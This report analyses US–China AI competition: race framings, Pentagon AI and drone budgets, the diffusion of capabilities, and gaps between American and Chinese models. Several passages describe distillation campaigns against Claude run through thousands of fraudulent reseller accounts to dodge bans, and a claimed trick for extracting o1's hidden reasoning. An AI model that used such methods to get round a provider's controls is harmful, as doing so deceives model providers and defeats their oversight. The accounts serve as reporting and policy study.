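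The race to the bottom differs from the other four races on Kahl and Mitre's list because nobody is trying to win it. It results from competing too hard in the other four. Kahl and Mitre include it to argue that the two governments should share information about accidents and safety methods while they go on competing.

Chan defines his races by what Chinese companies are trying to do, not by what the United States needs to win. In the efficiency race, they try to get more out of limited compute. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only some parts of the network for each piece of text. Quantization saves memory by storing the weights as less precise numbers, so the model may even run on a personal device. Chan acknowledges that distillation from American models may explain part of the Chinese success, but he thinks it doesn't explain all of it, because Chinese laboratories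 also publish innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

Chan uses "adoption" mainly to mean persuading people around the world to build on Chinese models, which companies give away in the hope of selling services later. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and robots, where China can use its large electronics industry and cheap manufacturing. In *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a Brookings podcast from June, Chan added that each robot in a Chinese factory collects data that developers can use to improve the next one. He expected the United States to lead in the virtual world and China to innovate faster in the physical one.

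Kahl and Mitre describe the United States and China as competing in every contest, while Chan describes them as having partly chosen different ones. R. David Edelman of MIT, who joined Chan on the podcast, said that American laboratories were "chasing the prize" and that China was "chasing the application". If he is right, the two countries do not share the goal that a single race would require.

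But some of the difference may come from necessity. Chan himself attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficiency partly to American chip controls and a shortage of money. A company that cannot afford the largest data centres may choose cheaper goals and return to the frontier when it can. Chinese government policy is better evidence of a real difference in goals, because the reasons behind the AI+ Initiative would remain even if chips were plentiful.

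### A two-power order without a winner

By January 2026, Kahl had moved to a position between the single-race view and Horowitz's. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he predicted "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which two powers stand far above the rest, as in the Cold War, but lead in different things. American companies would provide the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would sell somewhat weaker and cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

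Kahl thus agrees with Anthropic that two countries lead, but sees no reason why either should win outright. He noted that American firms controlled roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent, a gap that Chinese companies could not easily close. But for everyday tasks such as summarising documents or answering customers, the two countries' best models were already almost equally useful.

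Kahl thought the divided outcome had become more likely partly because President Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. That reason has since weakened, as Chan reports that Beijing then limited imports to protect its own chip makers. China's strength in manufacturing supports his forecast better because it does not depend on H200 imports.

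### If there is no finish line

Two American law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026), go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and deny that there is a race at all. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI competition has none, because armed forces keep acquiring new capabilities and rivals keep copying them. A country could win for good only by stopping the other from ever catching up, which would mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson call that a war of domination and think politicians who want one should say so openly.

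Arbel and Tokson find even less of a finish line in commerce. Social networks tend towards monopoly because each new member makes them more useful to the others. AI models benefit little from this effect, and customers can switch to a cheaper one. They conclude that an American lead in AI is worth having, as it would be in any other industry, but does not justify abandoning the usual cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, chemicals and cars.

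A lasting lead might still come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable successors that then do the same. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would require exponential progress, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Their case against the race depends on this forecast. If it is wrong, there may be a finish line, and a temporary lead could become permanent.

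Their argument works better against the comparison with the Moon race than against the idea of an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons in response to each other for decades without an agreed finish line, and hardly anyone objects to calling that a race. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can help to create one. If that has begun to happen, the competition is real enough to be dangerous, whatever it is called. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society makes a more moderate case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

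### Several contests, one rivalry?

A supporter of the single-race view can accept all these lists but say they describe parts of one rivalry. Anthropic does this with its four fronts, arguing that better models also attract users at home and abroad, and that every front needs compute. It expects advanced models to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would extend to other technologies. Even Kahl and Mitre warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose "the broader contest".

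The objection is right about how governments behave. The US government has the same rival, China, in mind when it restricts chips, promotes exports and urges the Pentagon to use AI. The two countries compete in five things, but it would be odd to say that they therefore have five separate relationships.

A single rivalry can still contain many races. A decathlon has one winner because an agreed table converts the results of its ten events into points. AI competition has no such table, so nobody can say how many factory robots would make up for a model six months behind. Kahl told Chivvis that people in Washington agree on the need to compete with China but not on what the end state should be.

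A lead in one contest could settle the rest if it carried over, but so far it has not done so reliably. In 2024 the United States had the best models, while China installed more than eight times as many industrial robots as the United States did. Sometimes a lead in one contest even helps the other country in another, as when the American advantage in chips encouraged Chinese companies to make their models more efficient. Leads could carry over more reliably if models became able to design robots, run factories and plan military operations with little help. Until then, "one rivalry with several contests" describes relations between the two countries better than "one race" or "five races".

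That answer does not settle whether Horowitz was right, because he was counting countries, not contests. The United States and China could compete in a dozen fields without France or Singapore becoming a serious competitor. By Kahl's figures, companies outside the two countries control about a fifth of the world's AI compute, roughly twice China's share. But these companies do not act as one competitor, and they need more than compute to build a frontier model. Horowitz's prediction holds only if at least some of them turn what they have, or can copy, into capabilities that the two leaders cannot ignore.

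## Does military AI spending amount to an arms race?

Countries can compete over AI in commerce and science without arming against each other. Whether they are also in an arms race depends on the definition. The best-known definition comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who asked in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) whether a dispute between major powers was more likely to end in war if they had been in an arms race beforehand. To answer this, he needed a way to distinguish an arms race from ordinary military modernisation.

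Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries. The growth has to come from the competition, not from unrelated domestic causes. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace took 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as the normal growth rate. In a race, spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25 per cent.

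Wallace found that 23 of 28 disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with only 3 of 71 others. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, could not reproduce this result and criticised the index behind it, partly because the index could register a race when only one side was building up. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, used other measures and found that 26 per cent of disputes with an arms race led to war, against 8 per cent of those without. Arms races do seem to go with a higher risk of war, though the link is much weaker than Wallace believed.

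### Scharre's test in 2021

Paul Scharre applied Wallace's definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable and closely interdependent, but thought their spending did not meet the definition. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre called such estimates crude but concluded that the sum was far too small for an arms race. Private companies were investing more, but mostly not in weapons.

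Wallace's test measures how fast the whole military budget grows, whereas 0.7 per cent is AI's share of the budget. Still, a share that small limits how much AI could have contributed to growth. Doubling AI spending in a year would have raised the Pentagon's budget by only 0.7 per cent. To produce 10 per cent growth on its own, AI spending would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $75 billion. The Pentagon requested sums on that scale for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

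### Growth in total spending

The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, gives a total of $861.9 billion for fiscal 2025 and $1,009.1 billion for 2026. That is an increase of 17 per cent, or about 14 per cent if inflation was 3 per cent. The request for 2027 is $1,450 billion, another 44 per cent more. On these figures, the United States passed Wallace's threshold in 2026 and would pass it by a much wider margin in 2027 if the request were approved.

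But nearly all of the 2026 increase was one-off money. The Pentagon's regular annual budget rose from $848.3 billion to $857.6 billion, or 1.1 per cent, which was less than inflation. The 2027 request again includes a one-off sum, of $350 billion. The administration wants Congress to approve that money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

Congress has not done so. A stopgap law funds the department only until 11 December, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). After the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the reconciliation bill was probably dead, and reported that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap.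 Trump renewed his call for the money a week later, but Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that it was unclear whether enough Republicans would vote for it.

The table shows what three possible decisions would mean, assuming 3 per cent annual inflation. The last column is a two-year average because Wallace fitted curves to each country's spending rather than relying on single jumps. In the second row, for example, 1,100 divided by 861.9 is 1.276, which over two years is growth of 13 per cent a year before inflation and 9.7 per cent after.

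| Decision on fiscal 2027 | Pentagon total | Real growth over 2026 | Average real growth a year since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | $1,450 billion | 39.5% | 25.9% |
| Annual budget as requested, no one-off money | $1,100 billion | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Total capped at $1 trillion | $1,000 billion | −3.8% | 4.6% |

The same country could thus count as racing, close to racing or spending normally, depending on a vote in Congress. The table probably exaggerates the swings because it shows budget authority, which is permission to commit money. Wallace measured outlays, the money a government spends, and the Pentagon spends a large one-off grant over several years.

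An arms race also requires a rival whose spending is growing abnormally fast. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025, with very little inflation. Outside estimates put its total spending well above the official figure but growing at about the same pace. This is faster than the rate Wallace considered normal but too slow to count as a race. If Congress grants the full request, the American build-up will be abnormal but the Chinese one will not. Critics thought Wallace's index could wrongly count this kind of one-sided build-up as a race.

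Not all of the growth in American defence spending comes from rivalry with China. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the $350 billion includes $29.9 billion to repair barracks, family housing and other facilities, and $47.0 billion for munitions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* attributes the need for munitions partly to American operations in 2026, which showed how low stocks were. It names Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries alongside China. It puts its recommended defence budget at 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

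Russia and Germany come closer to meeting the test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 military spending rose in real terms by 38 per cent in Russia and 28 per cent in Germany. Germany was responding to Russia, but Russia was mainly paying for its war in Ukraine rather than competing with Germany. Although this resembles an arms race, neither increase had much to do with AI, since most of the money went on soldiers, ammunition and conventional weapons.

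### Growth in the AI budget

The Pentagon's requests for AI and drones have grown much faster than its total request. For fiscal 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). For 2027 it asked for $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, four times as much, and $20.6 billion for defences against drones, more than six times as much. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office set up in 2025 to find and test drones, received $225.9 million in 2026 and could get up to $54.6 billion under the 2027 request, about 240 times as much.

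The AI request also includes $46.0 billion for data centres and other computing infrastructure that the government would mostly own. This programme had no money in 2025 or 2026, so its growth rate cannot be calculated. Together with the drone programme and two smaller AI items, it makes up $102.5 billion of the one-off request, equal to about 10 per cent of the whole 2026 budget. If Congress granted this money on top of existing spending, these items alone could raise the total to Wallace's threshold, which AI spending could not have done in 2020.

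Little of this growth remains without the one-off money. The request for autonomous systems falls from $54.0 billion to $14.8 billion, only 10 per cent more than the 2026 request. The amount the Pentagon lists under AI and command networks falls from $58.5 billion to $12.5 billion, or 1.1 per cent of a $1.1 trillion budget. Scharre gave a similar share, roughly 1 per cent, in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

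Both chambers have drafted bills that provide far less than the administration wants. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group. The committee moved some of the one-off requests into the annual budget because it thinks such programmes need steady funding. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the drone effort, told reporters in September that he did not know whether it would get the full $53.6 billion. He was most concerned that it would get nothing and lose momentum.

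The American AI budget would grow extraordinarily fast if Congress granted the full request, but fairly modestly if it granted only the annual part. In either case, total spending by the United States and China together does not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, because China's growth is too slow. The request is still good evidence of what the administration wants, and Chinese planners may respond to it before Congress votes.

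### Why nobody can simply count it

Military AI is harder to count than warships because it is a component of other things, and an accountant has to decide how much of a drone, a fighter jet or an intelligence office is "AI". Only $4.5 billion of the Pentagon's proposed $53.6 billion drone programme, for instance, is specifically for the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together. The Pentagon wants $13.5 billion for supplies and transport, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms, and another $4.3 billion for staff, exercises and upkeep.

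The answer depends heavily on where one draws the line. All the figures below come from the same request.

| What counts as military AI | Fiscal 2027 request | Share of the $1,450 billion total |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI methods | $2.2 billion | 0.2% |
| The above, plus putting AI into existing systems and office work | $9.0 billion | 0.6% |
| Everything listed under AI and joint command networks | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
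| The above, plus drones and other autonomous systems | $112.5 billion | 7.8% |
| The above, plus defences against drones | $133.1 billion | 9.2% |

The largest total is about sixty times the smallest. Scharre's 2020 figure covered research and development, so it is probably most comparable to the first two rows, which would mean the share has hardly changed. But the Pentagon also plans to pay for much of its drone effort from research accounts, because officials expect the designs to change every few weeks. Someone who counted by account instead of purpose would find an enormous increase in research.

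Published spending figures vary with the source used and what is counted. An article on the military news site Defence Blog used the procurement tables and reported less than a tenth of the $46.0 billion that the Department of War's overview gives for the same programme. The slides in the department's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) give more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, while the drone programme alone is $53.6 billion. Some spending is also secret, and the department says only that $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" will speed up disruptive capabilities.

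Comparing countries is even harder because China publishes a total for defence spending but no figure for military AI. This means there is no official Chinese figure to check claims like Alexandr Wang's that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks the rivalry is better described as a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make others less safe. Horowitz also saw this pattern in it. The political scientist Charles Glaser asked in 1997 why this effect should matter, since a state may want its rival to feel less secure and therefore avoid a war. But if the rival responds, both may spend more and end up no safer, or they may change warfare in a way that harms them both. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and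 neither army gained much.

Scharre's main worry about AI is speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. An army that fears being too slow has a reason to automate, and its opponent then has the same reason. Neither gains an advantage, but commanders on both sides may lose the ability to limit or stop the fighting. Automated trading has caused a similar problem in financial markets, where prices can collapse within minutes. Two states at war have no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading.

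Armies may also rush new systems into service before testing them properly. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case is weak evidence that rivalry causes such haste, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and not a foreign competitor.

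The security dilemma has a clear advantage over Wallace's definition when the weapon is software. An update that lets existing drones choose their own targets might alarm a neighbour but cost too little for a budget test to detect. However, the security dilemma has no threshold, so almost any two wary states with armed forces qualify, and it cannot show that one rivalry is more intense than another. Wallace's test is more useful for establishing that a government is not in a race.

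The idea applies wherever two states can hurt each other and neither can check what the other's systems do, not only to the United States and China. These pairs also affect one another. When Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the American drone request to DefenseScoop, he pointed to the fighting between drones in Ukraine, where the United States is not a combatant. If China responds to American drones, it will be reacting indirectly to a war between two other countries.

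Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that regional wars generally serve as testing grounds for military AI, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. They think such wars probably speed up military AI competition among the great powers, but are less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. Their assessments are qualitative and assume that capable AI will reach smaller states and armed groups. They note that the skills passed from war zones to violent groups elsewhere have so far been human ones, such as flying a drone in combat.

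There are many security dilemmas, some much stronger than others. An Indian drone programme may greatly worry Pakistan but not Brazil. The United States and China matter most because each can threaten the other and many countries buy their weapons or copy their methods. But even if the two stopped responding to each other, Russia and Ukraine, or India and Pakistan, would still have reasons to automate.

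## How quickly do AI capabilities cross borders?

India, Pakistan and other rivals can automate their forces only with AI they can build, buy or copy. Most countries can only use models that others have built. China is an exception, because several Chinese laboratories can build models close to the best American ones.

### How a capability travels

Laboratories can learn a method from a published paper. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and laboratories worldwide now use it. But a paper does not provide training data or compute, and it seldom describes failed experiments. Some published ideas also help rich laboratories most, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The transformer, for instance, saves proportionally more compute in larger training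 runs.

A laboratory can also benefit from knowing that a rival has succeeded. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Knowing that something works helps a follower avoid some failed approaches, but the follower still has to find out how it works, and the experiments can take a lot of compute. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

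An open-weight release gives others a model's capabilities, but not the training data or skill needed to build its successor. Developers also cannot enforce safeguards on a model running on someone else's computer. Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, publishes the weights of its GLM models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

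People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas did not work, but not the data or the data centres. The United States probably gains more from such moves than it loses. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

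Theft can move almost any AI technology across borders, depending on what the thief can reach. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while he was working with Chinese start-ups. Files like these help a rival design a data centre, but the rival still needs someone to make the chips. Stolen model weights would be more immediately useful, because they would give a rival a model that its owner had chosen not to publish. Nobody knows how often such thefts succeed, because successful thefts can go undetected.

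### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is adjusted to strengthen whatever led to good answers. The company said that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each answer. It kept the details secret and hid the model's intermediate steps from users.

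Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and published both the weights and a paper explaining the method. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning was worth a large investment, and DeepSeek already had a suitable technique. In February 2024 it had described GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a second large model to estimate how well each attempt is going.

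Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its guess for OpenAI's o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as many. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek tricked OpenAI's service into revealing the hidden reasoning steps and then trained on them. DeepSeek later denied copying them.

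R1 did not quite match the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. R1 scored about 139 on Epoch's index, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank near Washington. The o1 preview had scored 135 and the full version 142. OpenAI released a stronger reasoning model, o3, in April 2025, and by the end of that year Epoch AI had recorded no Chinese model scoring above it. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did so in January 2026, nine months after o3. The four-month gap between the o1 preview and R1 was unusually short, perhaps because reasoning models were new and the first improvements were easier to make.

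R1 then spread much further than o1 had, because anyone could download it. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school pupils, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent, and another, with 1.5 billion and small enough to run on a laptop, scored 28.9 per cent.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

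Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. A competitor can do the same with a model it does not own by asking it many questions and training on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. Its post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

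Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers with large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. On average, each of the 24,000 accounts had fewer than 700 exchanges, which would look normal for a busy programmer. The pattern of near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing was visible only when accounts were compared. Anthropic says it used technical data attached to the requests to trace them to particular laboratories and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers.

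MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges and DeepSeek over 150,000. DeepSeek prompted Claude to explain, step by step, how it might have reached an answer it had already given, and the replies could be used to train another model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning.

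Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told US senators about a later, larger campaign. Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. SCSP puts the total for the four companies at 44.8 million or more, but warns that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for the chip controls it has long supported. The details about timing and accounts make it likely that something of the kind happened, but they don't show how much it helped.

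### Why distillation does not explain all Chinese progress

Anthropic writes that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert helped to build, learned from about 20 billion tokens of this kind in one stage of training, so this much data could have improved MiniMax's models considerably.

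Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Yet when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, it rated the model the best Chinese one so far. If distillation from Claude were the main source of progress, MiniMax should have been ahead. But DeepSeek may have used other American models, or accounts that Anthropic missed. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come close to that if they were very long.

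A stronger reason is how reasoning models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts and mistakes, and another model's attempts cannot replace them. Generating these attempts uses most of the compute. A laboratory that distils Claude still has to build a reinforcement learning system and pay to run it, and published research from Chinese laboratories shows that they do this well. Distillation also takes skill, because training on a good teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse.

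Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but by less than the tenfold gap between many Chinese companies and the leaders. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and doubts that Chinese progress would slow substantially without access to American models. Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag, but nobody has shown by how many months. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores cannot show how much a laboratory copied and how much it worked out for itself.

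### Two gaps, measured in months

The gap between American and Chinese models is distinct from the gap between closed models, whose weights are secret, and open-weight models. The two gaps are similar now because the leading American models are closed and nearly all the leading Chinese ones are open. They would diverge if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, and Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. The most careful estimates come from Epoch AI, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

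| Gap | Measured by | What it covers | Lag | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US to China, general ability | Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Between 4 and 14 months at different times |
| US to China, general ability | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | A single model |
| Closed to open, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | 6 months on a stricter test |
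| Closed to open, hacking | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 |

Epoch AI measures China's lag on any given day as the time since the best American score on its index was last no higher than the best Chinese score that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. According to Digital Today, CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

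To allow for errors in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times, each time drawing a different random sample from the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This lenient test gives an average lag of four months, which grows to six if the open model's best estimate has to be higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to make up at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

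UK AISI compared models only on hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that, in 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that require many steps.

### Kimi K3 and after

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights within eleven days. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the newest American models in one web programming test. Lambert's more cautious estimate, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, was that the lag had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

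The lag between American and Chinese models depends on how one measures it. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways around this. The Chinese model K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. The first method counts from the release of an American model at about K3's level. GPT-5.5, which scored 158 in Epoch's May data, came out on 23 April, so the lag is twelve weeks. The second counts from the release of a clearly better model. Fable 5 came out in June, so the lag is less than seven weeks. The third assumes steady progress of 14 points a year, which makes the 5-point gap equal to just over four months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, which matches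 5 points out of 163.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores suggested. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

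The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the hacking results as support for the charge. The results are consistent with distillation, since a model trained on Claude's answers about programming would not necessarily acquire Claude's skill at breaking into computers. But they would also be consistent with Moonshot having focused on programming without distilling Claude.

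The American lead has since grown again. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that by 8 December 2026 no Chinese model was in the top ten of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the two figures are not comparable. Part of the increase is real, because in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. On this evidence, China has mostly been three to nine months behind since early 2025, with no steady trend.

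### Six months against two years

Whether a lag of several months matters to an army depends partly on how long it takes to use a new model. Suppose the leader has a model today, its rival will have a comparable one in six months, and the leader's military takes two years to field a system built on the leader's model. When that system enters service, the rival will have had its own model for 18 months.

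That does not mean the leader has no advantage. If the rival's military also takes two years, its system arrives six months after the leader's. In general,

lead in the field = lag between models + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

If the rival needs one year to field its system, the leader's advantage is 6 + 12 − 24 = −6 months, so the rival fields first. If the rival needs three years, the leader fields its system 18 months earlier. A difference in fielding time can easily outweigh the difference between the models.

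The example assumes that the lag stays at six months, that the rival knows what to build, and that a model with a similar score is equally good at the military task. K3's hacking results show that the last assumption can be badly wrong. The example also assumes that the leader's system still runs on the model the project started with. A military that can replace the model through a software update might have the latest one when the system enters service.

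Hacking is the clearest exception to the two-year delay. An intelligence agency that can use a new model within a month would have five months of use before a rival six months behind had anything similar. In that time, it could find and exploit flaws that the rival did not yet know about. Anthropic's fears about Claude Mythos Preview therefore do not depend on a long lead, unlike claims about drones or tanks.

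### What the measurements miss

Public tests leave out models that their makers have not released. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, the true gap could be up to four months longer than the measured one. Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would shorten the true gap. Competitors also cannot distil a model while it stays private.

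American laboratories reveal less than they used to. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. This secrecy slows the spread of methods, but once a company sells a new kind of model, competitors know that it works. After o1, that knowledge was enough for several laboratories to start work on their own versions.

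Benchmarks may also overstate how well followers perform. Epoch AI finds evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Interconnects says Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the leaders than they are. Artificial Analysis raised the share of unpublished questions in its index to 60 per cent, and Huxiu links part of the Chinese fall in the ranking to that change. After all these corrections, the lag is probably longer than the table suggests, but nobody can say by how much.

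### Diffusion to everyone else

Far fewer countries can build such models than can use them. France's Mistral AI is one of the strongest AI companies outside the United States and China. In data from Epoch AI, its Mistral Large 2 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024, ten weeks after GPT-4o's release. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored 12 points below o3, released three weeks earlier, and 4 points below DeepSeek's R1, released that January. Mistral Medium 3 was not a reasoning model, and its score is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that the advance behind o1 reached China before France, even though France faced no American hostility.

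Chinese companies have become a major source of models for other countries. Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026) cites a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which found that Chinese open models made up about 41 per cent of worldwide downloads over the past year. CAISI had already noted a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models in September 2025. Downloads exaggerate use, because one company may download the same file many times and never build a product on it. They also leave out the many people who use closed American models through a website or an app.

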